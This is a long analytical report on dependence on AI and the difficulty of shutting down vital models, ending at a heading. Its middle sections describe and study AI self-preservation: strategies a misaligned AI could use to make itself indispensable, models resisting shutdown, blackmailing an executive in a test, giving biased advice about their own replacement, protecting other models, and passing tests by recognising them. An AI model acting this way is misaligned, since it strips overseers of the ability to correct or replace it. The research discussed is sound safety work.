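The hospital group gets no help from DORA or the British regime, because both cover only finance. If it were in the EU, it could use the Data Act's cloud-switching rules, which have applied since September 2025. A customer can leave a cloud service with no more than two months' notice, and the supplier must normally complete the move within 30 days. If meeting that deadline is technically impossible, the supplier can take up to seven months. From January 2027, suppliers may no longer charge for switching.

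These rules should make it cheaper to move records and other data, but they don't entitle the customer to the supplier's trade secrets. A hospital could therefore take its scans and reports but not the model that reads them. It is also unclear how far the rules cover access to an AI model that a developer sells directly. Even where they apply, they require the old supplier to keep the service running during the move, and in a shutdown the service would already be off.

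### When every customer leaves at once

An exit plan usually assumes that one customer leaves while everyone else stays. That customer can choose a date, run the old and new systems side by side, and expect the new supplier to have capacity. But if a model is shut down, all its customers have to look for a substitute on the same day.

Suppose three AI providers serve a country's hospitals. Provider A handles 40% of the work, B and C handle 30% each, and B and C each have room for another 5% of the total. Every hospital that uses A has a plan to move to B or C, and any one hospital could easily do so alone. But if A's model goes offline, they all have to move at once, and B and C can take only a quarter of A's work. Each plan was sensible by itself, but together they leave the other three-quarters without a provider.

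Specialists could be just as scarce. If 400 hospitals each need five specialists for four weeks to connect and test a new system, and only 200 are available, the specialists can work on 40 hospitals at a time. The average hospital would finish after 22 weeks and the last after 40, although a hospital that had tested its plan alone would have expected to finish in four.

Some of these shortages would ease with time. B could rent the computers that ran A's model and use them to run its own, perhaps within days if they belonged to a cloud company. Training more specialists would take longer. Meanwhile, B and C might sell their spare capacity to the highest bidder, and an advertising agency could outbid an emergency department. DORA has no rule for sharing out scarce substitutes, so a government would have to decide during the emergency who should be served first.

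Customers who expect a shortage also have a reason to leave early. This resembles a bank run, in which people withdraw their savings because they expect others to do so. A provider that sees early signs of misalignment in its AI might therefore keep quiet, because a cautious warning could send its customers to rivals overnight. Leaving early has one advantage over a bank run, which is that every customer that moves safely before a shutdown makes the shutdown less disruptive.

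In September 2013, the US company Nirvanix, which stored data for businesses, gave its customers about two weeks to remove their files, and later roughly two more. A customer with a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would have needed about three months to copy it over a connection of one gigabit per second. Nirvanix was a small company, and its customers could at least copy their files, whereas a hospital cannot copy an AI model that runs only on the provider's computers.

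British regulators recognise part of this problem. The Bank of England points out that dividing responsibility between a supplier and each customer does not account for the combined effect of many customers losing the service at once. Article 29 of DORA has the same weakness, because it requires a bank to examine its own reliance on a supplier but not whether its competitors have all chosen the same fallback. Supervisors could find this out from the standard EU register, where companies report whether they have identified an alternative supplier and can name it. If 300 banks name the same one, supervisors can compare the banks' combined needs with that supplier's spare capacity.

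### Do companies test their exit plans?

DORA requires banks to test their exit plans "sufficiently", but good public figures are lacking on how many have moved an important service to a substitute as a test. The word "sufficiently" also leaves room for very different exercises. In a tabletop exercise, managers talk through the plan in a meeting, which can reveal an expired contract or a missing phone number but not whether the substitute gives reliable answers. To find that out, staff have to do real work with the substitute while the bank pays for both systems.

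The registers hint at how well prepared companies were before DORA took effect. In a 2024 rehearsal, about 1,000 financial companies sent European supervisors their lists of technology contracts, and only 6.5% of the lists passed all 116 data checks. About half of the others failed fewer than five checks, so many of the faults were probably minor, and the companies have since had two years to improve. Still, a bank with an incomplete list of suppliers may not know that one of its programs relies on a particular AI model, in which case it cannot plan to replace that model.

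Untested plans can contain hidden faults. The AWS customers' backup instructions, for example, relied on controls that were also down. With a tested plan, the Pentagon might have replaced Claude in much less than the seven months it needed.

Even a successful test by one bank gives regulators little evidence about whether all banks could switch at once, because the substitute has spare capacity when only one bank needs it. To learn more, regulators would have to ask all the banks that use a model to switch to their fallbacks at the same time, at least for a few hours. The Bank of England is working to include AI scenarios in its cyber and operational tests of the financial sector, according to Breeden. If only one bank loses its AI in those scenarios, the tests will not capture the competition for substitutes that a shutdown would cause.

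## Could a misaligned AI make itself indispensable on purpose?

In the cases so far, dependence came from the choices of people and companies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that AI will become entrenched in the same way, through gains in efficiency rather than a seizure of power. A misaligned AI could in theory deliberately increase this dependence so that people would hesitate to switch it off. No known study shows a model doing this, but some models act to prevent a shutdown in tests, and many give biased advice about their own replacement.

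### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the claim that an AI with a long-term goal will usually achieve more of it by staying in use. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that many different goals make the same intermediate steps useful. The AI needs no survival instinct, as Chin (2026) stresses in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, but it does need a goal that outlasts the current task. For example, staying in use until next year would not help a model whose only aim is to read one scan now.

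An AI that people need is less likely to be removed, even if it never openly resists. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a hospital will replace its AI this year. Sabotage would cut this to 1% if nobody noticed, but there is a 50% chance that somebody would notice, and the hospital would then certainly remove the AI. The overall chance of removal would be 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 100% = 50.5%, about five times what it was. Becoming harder to replace might cut the chance only to 6%, but it would look like good service and so carry little risk. To reason this way, the AI would have to know that people might remove it and predict what would make them hesitate.

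The AI may therefore favour actions that make its removal more disruptive, as long as they don't interfere too much with its goal. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to influence whether someone presses their shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. In Thornley's model, an agent prevents shutdown by lowering the probability that someone presses the button, so making people reluctant to press it would count. This step requires the most ability, because the AI would have to pursue its aim for months without anyone noticing. Its copies might not need to remember or coordinate anything, though, since each could reach the same conclusion from the same goal.

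*Existential Indifference* (2026) presents a thought experiment about an AI that has supported research programmes for five years. The AI exaggerates how indispensable it is, withholds information that would make it easier to replace, and creates dependencies.

### Why it would look like commercial success

An AI could make itself harder to remove in several ways, and each has an innocent explanation.

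| What the AI does | Ordinary explanation | What would suggest a strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Produces software or procedures that only it can maintain | Nobody asked for documentation | It documents its work well unless a rival model is due to take over |
| Advises people to use it more widely | It is useful, or its provider trained it to sell | It recommends itself more strongly than an equally good system in the same position |
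| Neglects backups and manual procedures | Managers gave them low priority | It maintains other rarely used records but not the ones needed to replace it |
| Encourages loyalty among users | People like a pleasant assistant | It plays up the relationship when a replacement is near |

All four would tend to increase the provider's sales, so the provider would have little reason to investigate. Investigators could not tell from the amount of dependence whether the AI had encouraged it on purpose. They would have to test whether the AI behaves differently when its own removal is at stake, for instance by giving it the same task with and without that risk and keeping everything else the same.

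Even a clear difference might come from the provider's wish to keep customers. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users of AI companions describe being told that the companion needed them and that their relationship was irreplaceable. Some felt obliged to look after the companion. One user suspected that the platform was partly nudging her to chat. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the concern that AI systems could win public support by cultivating such attachment. The users' accounts show that such appeals work on some people, but not that a model makes them in order to stay in use.

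### Palisade's shutdown tests

The research group Palisade asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, it warned them that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user instructed them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Stating that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered Grok 4's rate to 2%.

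Other accounts of Grok 4 differ sharply. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter instructions raised the model's resistance to shutdown from 93% to 97%. Palisade varied both the wording and the position of the instruction, so the accounts may describe different versions of the test. If so, small changes to the instructions can determine whether a model resists at all.

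The models may have just been trying to finish the task. Thorstad describes a follow-up in which a Google DeepMind team also told three models how to comply with the shutdown. Resistance disappeared, even when the team said it would wipe the model and replace it with a better one. But Chin reports that Palisade found more resistance when it told models they would never run again. That result is harder to explain as confusion about instructions.

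Models that avoid shutdown probably do so mainly to finish their task, which gives some support to the argument that a misaligned AI might make itself indispensable on purpose. That reason to stay on lasts a few minutes when the task is a set of maths problems, but it might last a year for an AI with a year-long assignment.

### The blackmail experiment

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that day. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful ways to achieve its goal. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) gives blackmail rates of 79% to 96%, but these are for the models that blackmailed most often, not all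 16. Telling models not to blackmail anyone made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it.

Critics consider the scenario contrived. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* argues that the blackmail, like the resistance in Palisade's tests, may result from conflicting instructions. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the aim was to have results "visceral enough to land with people". The results can still be true, but a scenario built to provoke blackmail cannot show how often a model would try it in ordinary work. The behaviour was fairly easy to reduce. In a later study of ten models, an outside channel for raising concerns cut the blackmail rate from 38.73% to 1.21%.

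Anthropic attributes this behaviour to a gap in training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of chats, with almost no examples of the model acting as an agent. The model seems to have treated the scenario with the fictional company as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. Training on examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, but examples that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%.

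According to Chin, recent Claude models never or almost never resort to blackmail in the original blackmail test. But Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on scenarios like those in a test can improve its score without improving its behaviour elsewhere. A provider could therefore eliminate blackmail and still miss quieter ways a model might avoid being replaced.

### Rarer in ordinary work

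This behaviour is much less common in more realistic tests. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven routine computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually prohibited. In one task, a model had to finish some analyses before the computer it was using went out of service. It could request more time or interfere with the shutdown. Across all the tasks, models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the official procedure could not work, which again suggests that the models were mainly trying to finish the task. Elstner reports scheming rates close to zero in four other realistic settings. The highest was 3%, for Gemini 3 Pro in one setting.

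Some models also protect other models. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI it had interacted well with. The researchers had not stressed completing a goal, an instruction that seems to cause much of the resistance in other experiments. If models behave like this outside the laboratory, a hospital could not rely on a second AI for neutral advice about removing the first.

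### Advice about their own replacement

The evidence closest to deliberate indispensability comes from *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026), which asked 23 models whether to replace an AI system with one that scored slightly better on standard tests. Each model considered 1,000 such scenarios twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The scores were identical both times, so an impartial adviser would have given the same answer in both roles.

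Thirteen of the 23 models reversed their advice in their own favour in more than 40% of scenarios. Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. When they were the system in use, biased models often cited switching costs and risks that nobody had mentioned, but they dismissed the same costs when they were the replacement. In scenarios where the system in use was a known security risk, the six models tested still reversed their advice in 31% to 78% of cases.

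A model told to speak as the current system may only be arguing for the side it was given. The bias was also strongest when the replacement was less than two percentage points better, which may be too small a gain to justify switching. In the one model for which the paper plots the comparison, a neutral adviser also usually kept the old system when the gap was small. Over all the scenarios, however, neutral advice was closer to what models said as the replacement, so most of the bias seems to come from models speaking as the current system. A low bias score may also reflect poor judgement, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to give way to models with worse results.

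Migliarini and colleagues show that a hospital shouldn't rely on its AI to estimate the cost of removing it. They do not show that a model would make itself indispensable on purpose, since each model only answered questions about an imaginary company. To test this directly, researchers could have copies of a model each run a simulated office for months, tell half of them that a rival will soon replace them, and compare how easily a successor could take over from each group.

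### How GPT-4o outlasted its withdrawal

Users' attachment to a model can keep it in use without the model planning it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, until then ChatGPT's main model, from the app without notice. Users protested; some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others said they had lost a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and it returned within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. By then, the company said, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. Some users protested again, but OpenAI kept to the date.

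OpenAI's training methods can explain much of this loyalty. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI blamed the flattery partly on training that rewarded the model when users gave its answers a thumbs-up. Such training can favour whatever makes people fond of a model, even if the model has no goal beyond the current conversation.

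As *Can't we just unplug it?* might have predicted, the protests delayed GPT-4o's withdrawal by six months even though a substitute was ready. But OpenAI had withdrawn the model for reasons other than safety, and bringing it back was a cheap way to keep subscribers. The company might have resisted the same protests if it had found signs of misalignment.

### Thorstad's criticism

Thorstad doubts that arguments about self-preservation show that a catastrophe is likely. An AI may have a goal that staying on would help it achieve, but it may also have others, such as respecting what people want, that favour shutting down. An AI would need to care very little about people to keep resisting while its actions led to disaster, and Thorstad thinks advocates of the argument have not shown that this is likely. He also points out that Palisade's test involved no serious harm and that most of the models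 complied once they had clear instructions.

One critic of Thornley's theorem argues that a request to shut down changes the situation. He compares the AI to his dog, which prefers to keep something disgusting in its mouth but drops it when told to. A request also gives the AI evidence that continuing could be dangerous, so an AI that cares at all about the consequences has a reason to comply.

The best reply is that people may never ask an AI they depend on to shut down. The AI could obey every such request and still have made people unwilling to make one. It also would not need to accept a catastrophe, since each step, such as leaving a procedure undocumented, would do little harm by itself. Thorstad explicitly leaves aside the broader requirement that an AI preserve people's ability to shut it down, which an AI would violate by deliberately making itself indispensable.

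This reply still needs evidence, because it assumes that the AI has a long-term goal and that no concern for people outweighs it. But an AI would need less indifference to people to make itself indispensable than to openly defy them during a disaster, so making itself indispensable is more plausible.

### An AI that wants to be switched off

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes reversing the AI's incentive to avoid shutdown by making shutdown its main goal and useful work its second choice. The proposal builds on *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024). Developers would put the shutdown button behind a barrier that only a dangerously capable AI could get past. A weaker AI would do its work because it couldn't reach the button, while a stronger one would switch itself off.

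Such an AI would have no reason to make itself indispensable in order to survive, but people could still come to depend on it. Conitzer imagines a powerful AI that works for years behind the barrier, until people depend on it heavily, perhaps even for their survival. Then it finds a way to the button and switches itself off. If the damage from the shutdown were not too immediate, people might manage by going back to an older model. But if a widely publicised discovery had shown the AI how to get past the barrier, older models might use that discovery to switch themselves off too. Conitzer therefore recommends barriers that an AI either gets past at once or never gets past.

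The plan also relies on developers to stop building stronger AI once an AI has switched itself off. Perez objects that no engineer can guarantee this, and Conitzer also warns that developers might just strengthen the barrier and turn the AI back on. A hospital that had let its radiologists go would probably ask the developers to turn it back on, and would have a much better reason than most of GPT-4o's users had.

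## What does a company or country lose by switching off alone?

A developer that has begun to distrust its own model may still leave it running because its rivals would keep running theirs. Governments reason the same way about other countries. If they are right, nobody will stop first, even when they would all be better off stopping together.

### What passes to rivals

A company that withdraws its model loses sales at once, and rivals quickly take them, as OpenAI did when the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. Whether the business comes back depends largely on how long the model is off. If switching to a rival takes four weeks of work, few customers will do it because of a three-day shutdown. After three months most will have switched, and returning would take another four weeks of work, so the company may have lost them for years.

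A company that switches off its model also slows its own research, because AI developers use their own models to write code and run experiments. It could keep using the model internally after withdrawing it from customers, but that would be reckless if the model is misaligned. Researchers who want to work on the most capable models may leave. A company that stopped for half a year could return one or two model generations behind its competitors.

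A country that gave up advanced AI would lose output, and if other countries kept using it, some of its exporters would lose customers to foreign competitors. Its armed forces would lose AI tools like Maven while other armies kept theirs. It would probably have less influence over international rules for a technology it no longer made. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, has more to lose than a country that mainly buys its AI from abroad.

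Briefly pausing one model causes very little of this damage. Anthropic, for example, kept selling its older models while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were off. The fear of falling years behind is therefore a weak reason not to stop a single model for a few weeks, though it is a serious objection to giving up advanced AI alone.

### A two-player example

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each run an advanced AI system that gives its owner a benefit of 10. Each system also has an expected harm (the probability of a disaster multiplied by the loss) of 8 to each rival, because a disaster would spread beyond one company or country. If both systems are on, each rival gets 10 − 8 − 8 = −6. The table also shows the results for an expected harm of 12.

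| | Harm of 8 | Harm of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | −6 each | −14 each |
| Both off | 0 each | 0 each |
| One off alone | −8 for the one that stopped, 2 for the other | −12 for the one that stopped, −2 for the other |

With a harm of 8, A does better by staying on, whatever B does. It gets −6 instead of −8 if B is on, and 2 instead of 0 if B is off. B faces the same choice, so both stay on and get −6, although both would get 0 if they both switched off. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a harm of 12, A does better by switching off, whatever B does. It gets −12 instead of −14 if B is on, and 0 instead of −2 if B is off.

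A cannot reduce the harm from B's system by switching off its own, so that harm makes no difference to A's choice. A only has to compare the benefit of its own system with the harm that system does to A. In this example, A does better by staying on if the harm from its own system is below 10. If that harm is below 5, both rivals are better off with both systems on than with both off, so the dilemma exists only when the harm is between 5 and 10.

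The race argument therefore depends on how much harm each side believes it would suffer. If a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm to each rival, the two columns of the table correspond to a 0.8% and a 1.2% chance of disaster. No existing test of an AI model can distinguish between these probabilities, so each side can easily believe whichever one suits it.

The example leaves out customers who switch to a rival. Suppose that whichever side stops alone loses business worth 3 to the other. Even with a harm of 12, A then gets −15 if it stops alone and −14 if both stay on. If the rival stops, A gets 1 by staying on and 0 by stopping too. Staying on is again the better choice for A, whatever the rival does. Reducing the loss from stopping alone could change A's decision even if nobody learned anything new about the danger.

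Adding the two harms together is also reasonable only when disasters are unlikely. Suppose each system has a 60% chance of causing a disaster that harms each rival by 20, and a second disaster would do no further damage. The expected harm from one system is 12, but with both on the chance of disaster is 84%, so each rival gets 10 − 16.8 = −6.8, which is better than the −12 from stopping alone. A will therefore stay on if it expects B to, but will stop if it is confident that B will too. Neither side gains by cheating, and they mainly need to reassure each other.

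### The British debate on a kill switch

In Britain, the race argument came up in a 2026 debate about whether ministers should have a kill switch. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) would let them order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI had caused or contributed to a failure or breach of important computer networks, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular drills. They could restart only after reporting the incident and taking steps to prevent another.

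The amendment counts large-scale disruption of essential services as a catastrophic risk. Shutting down a data centre could cause such disruption, but the amendment does not require services that rely on the centre to keep a fallback.

MPs debated the proposal on 16 June, four days after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. In Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cites the withdrawal as a reason to worry about relying on American suppliers. Britain had just lost access to a model because of a decision made in Washington, so a way to switch off AI for British users already existed, but British ministers did not control it. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Lord Clement-Jones later proposed an emergency power in the House of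 Lords and called it a vital safety net.

On 11 September the UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch". The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who said an emergency switch would do little to protect people in Britain because superintelligences created in the United States would still "steamroll" them.

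Both statements are probably true of dangers that start abroad, such as the harm from B's system in the example, which A cannot reduce by stopping its own. But Sobel's amendment deals with AI systems that people or essential services in Britain use. If the AI that ranks patients in British hospitals turned out to be misaligned, cutting it off would protect those patients even if every other country kept using it. The Cabinet Office has shown that a kill switch is not enough, but that is a weak reason for not having one.

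Some critics of the government want to go much further. On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development and use of superintelligence in Britain. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government called the bill the wrong approach. An international agreement fits the race argument better than a ban in one country because it addresses what rivals would do.

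The government has since moved closer to its critics' position. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October it proposed a clause giving it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes what seems to be the same amendment more modestly, as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Inspectors might discover a danger sooner, but they would still need a way to stop the system.

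Burnham then took up the international part of the letter in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (30 November 2026). He calls for countries to agree on four guardrails, including that people can tell when AI is going wrong "and step in", and that developers report incidents quickly. He hopes to get the G20 to agree to these as a "Manchester Compact". The proposal does not specify who would step in or whether they could order a shutdown.

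### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic promised in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the training of more powerful models, alone if necessary, if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026.

In the new version of its policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic now says it would delay development if it thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

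Unlike the two-player example, this argument assumes that a careful developer at the frontier makes everyone else's AI safer. That may be true, for instance if rivals copy its safety research. But Anthropic judges this for itself and earns a great deal of money if it decides that the assumption holds. A company in second place could also use the new condition to justify continuing at almost any level of danger, and several companies could each believe they were in second place.

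The change mainly concerns building new models. Anthropic's reasoning is a much weaker justification for running an existing model that has turned out to be misaligned, because such a model is a poor tool for safety research and the company could stay competitive by selling an older one.

### Ways to lower the penalty

Rivals can escape the dilemma if each promises to stop on condition that the other does. Each then chooses between payoffs of −6 and 0 instead of −6 and −8. For these promises to work, the rivals must agree in advance on a trigger, such as a specific test result, that obliges both to stop. Without one, each would argue during the crisis that the evidence applied only to the other's model.

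Companies and countries also need to verify that the other side has stopped. Inspectors could measure how much electricity a data centre uses, which would reveal whether most of its computers were idle. This method suits a shutdown of all advanced AI, but it is much less useful for shutting down a single model, because a computer running the banned model can look much like one running a permitted model. Hidden copies would be even harder to find.

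Even imperfect verification can deter cheating. Suppose the two rivals agree to a mutual shutdown for a year, and each system has a harm of 8. A rival that secretly stays on gains at a rate of 2 a year until the other notices and switches back on, after which both lose at a rate of 6 a year. The cheat comes out ahead only if it goes unnoticed for more than nine months. Inspectors would have less time if the cheat could use those months to build a decisive lead.

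Countries could also make it costly to stay outside an agreement, as members of the Montreal Protocol did by restricting trade in CFCs with non-members. For AI, the equivalent might be refusing to sell advanced chips to a country that would not join.

Companies or governments may benefit from an incident channel, where they warn one another about dangerous AI behaviour, even if none of them promises to switch off. If A shows B evidence that raises B's estimate of the harm from 8 to 12, B has a reason to switch off for its own sake. But B will suspect that A wants to slow it down, so A would have to provide evidence that B can check on its own models.

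### What governments and companies have agreed

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios. Officials could use the channel to warn each other about a misaligned model. The announcement does not commit either government to switching off any AI system.

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details, while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released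 after the talks. Even a written rule requiring human involvement would not keep a shutdown practical. An officer who approves an AI's list of targets is involved in the decision but may be unable to draw up a list without the AI.

Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limit on risk, according to The Next Web. An alert from one developer could prompt others to check their models for the same fault. But the text sets no shared condition for shutting a system down, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so a signatory that stopped would still face major rivals that had not made these promises.

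### The case for stopping first

Stopping first may also benefit a company. In 1982 someone put cyanide in capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, and seven people in the Chicago area died. Its maker, Johnson & Johnson, recalled about 31 million bottles across the United States. Tylenol's market share fell from about 35% to 8%, but it recovered most of the loss within about a year, which many people credit to the prompt recall. But the company had two advantages that an AI developer might lack. A criminal had caused the deaths, and customers could see the new tamper-resistant packaging, whereas nobody can confirm by inspecting a model that it is no longer misaligned.

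A company that stops first also makes it harder for its rivals to claim that stopping is impossible. If it publishes its evidence, the rivals' customers will ask whether the systems they use have the same problem. This pressure is more likely to work among companies that sell to the same hospitals and banks than between two armies.

A rival's dangerous system also doesn't by itself make it sensible to run one's own. With a harm of 12, A's own system only adds to its losses. Running it could make sense if it protects A, for example by detecting cyberattacks by B's system. But a misaligned AI is unreliable protection, and an older model that A still trusts might protect it well enough.

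The race argument also applies to only some uses of AI. An army may fear that it will lose a war if it alone switches off its AI, but the hospital group would not fall behind a foreign rival by going back to an older model for reading scans. If a government cites competition with China as a reason to keep that AI running, it exposes patients to a risk without improving the country's position in the race.

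## How strong must the evidence be before a vital AI is shut down?

The directors of the hospital group asked for another report before they would switch off their AI. Whether that was sensible depends on how likely a disaster was, how bad it would be and how much harm the shutdown would do. Switching the AI off could have been justified even if the directors thought the chance of a disaster was below 50%.

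### The shutdown threshold

Suppose a government can shut down a widely used AI at a cost of C. If it leaves the AI on, there is a probability p of a disaster that causes a loss of L. The expected loss from leaving it on is p × L, so shutting down is better when p × L exceeds C, or

p > C / L

Shutting down an AI is worth the cost if the probability that it would otherwise cause a disaster is higher than C / L, where C is the cost of the shutdown and L is the loss from the disaster. If C is $200 billion and L is $20 trillion, this shutdown threshold is 1%. A loss of $20 trillion is about a sixth of the world's yearly output, or equivalent to two million deaths valued at $10 million each.

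Growing dependence raises the threshold even if the AI becomes no safer. If the cost of shutdown, C, rises tenfold to $2 trillion, the threshold is 10%. A fallback that saves 80% of that cost lowers C to $400 billion and the threshold to 2%. A government facing a 5% chance of disaster should therefore shut the AI down if it has the fallback and leave it on if it doesn't.

A shutdown may also prevent only part of the loss, for instance because copies keep running abroad. If it prevents a share e of the expected loss, the threshold becomes C / (e × L).

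| | Shutdown cost | Threshold if shutdown averts the whole loss | Threshold if it averts half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little dependence | $200 billion | 1% | 2% |
| Heavy dependence | $2 trillion | 10% | 20% |
| Heavy dependence with a fallback | $400 billion | 2% | 4% |

If society depends heavily on the AI and shutting it down averts only 5% of the loss from a disaster, the government would spend $2 trillion to avert at most $1 trillion in losses. Shutting it down would then be a mistake even if the disaster were certain.

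The formula becomes much less useful when the possible loss includes human extinction. At $10 million a life, eight billion deaths come to $80,000 trillion, so a shutdown costing $200 billion would be worthwhile if the chance of extinction exceeded 1 in 400,000. No existing test could show that an AI is that safe, so anyone following the formula would have to shut down almost every advanced AI. Some people accept that conclusion. Others object that switching AI off might also cause an enormous loss, for example if AI would have stopped a pandemic, and that C should include this small risk. Nobody can estimate either probability well enough to settle the matter.

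### How much one warning should change

Imagine 10,000 AI systems, of which 1% are misaligned. A test catches 90% of the misaligned systems and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 misaligned systems and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Of the 585 flagged systems, 90 are misaligned, or about 15%. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

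(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

A flagged system has a 15% chance of being bad, which people may confuse with the 90% of bad systems that the test catches. Although most alarms are false, ignoring one would be a mistake, because 15% is above all three thresholds for a shutdown that averts the whole loss.

But those thresholds refer to the probability of a disaster, and a misaligned AI may not cause one. If one in five misaligned systems would cause a disaster, the alarm raises the chance of disaster from 0.2% to about 3%. That justifies a shutdown at a threshold of 1% or 2%, but not at 10%. A country with a good fallback should therefore switch the AI off, while a country without one should keep it on after the same alarm.

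The answer also depends heavily on the starting estimate of a 1% chance of misalignment, which nobody has measured. Someone who starts at 0.1% should put the chance at about 2% after the alarm, while someone who starts at 5% should put it at 49%. Two experts can therefore agree on a test's accuracy and still disagree about the shutdown. Similarly, the officials and Anthropic staff who argued over Fable 5 in June drew opposite conclusions from the same jailbreak.

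### When waiting pays

Suppose the government has the fallback, so that a shutdown costs $400 billion. After the first alarm, leaving the AI on has an expected loss of about $615 billion. A second test would be as accurate as the first and make unrelated mistakes, but it takes a month. If the disaster would come within a year and is equally likely in any month, waiting adds about $51 billion to the expected loss.

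If the second test also raises an alarm, the chance that the AI is misaligned rises to 77%, and the government shuts it down. If the AI passes, the chance falls to about 2%, and the government can reasonably leave it on. The AI passes in 82% of cases, so the government usually avoids the shutdown. The government's total expected loss is about $180 billion, less than half the cost of an immediate shutdown.

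Suppose a misaligned AI can recognise the second test and behave well during it, so the test catches only 20% of misaligned systems. An AI that passes is still 13% likely to be misaligned. The government should then shut the AI down whatever the result, so waiting for the test only adds a month of risk.

| | Expected loss with a reliable second test | Expected loss if a misaligned AI usually passes |
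|---|---|---|
| Shut down now | $400 billion | $400 billion |
| Leave on without testing | $615 billion | $615 billion |
| Test for a month, then choose the better option | $180 billion | $451 billion |

More evidence is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. A hospital director who asks for another report should be able to say which findings would make them switch the AI off. If no finding would, asking for the report only delays the decision.

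Waiting also raises C, the loss a shutdown would cause, if customers keep building their work around the AI. If C grows by 5% a month, it is 80% higher after a year, and a 2% threshold for shutting the AI down rises to 3.6%. A shutdown then requires stronger evidence than it did a year earlier. People harmed by shutting down a harmless AI cannot get back what they lost. But the government can turn the AI back on, whereas it cannot undo a disaster that kills two million people, so it has reason to act on weaker evidence than a comparison of average losses would require.

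Switching the AI off during the test is often the best choice. In the first example, a month's pause is worthwhile if it costs less than the $51 billion of risk it removes. By contrast, Merck kept selling Vioxx and the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying while the evidence accumulated.

### The case against acting early

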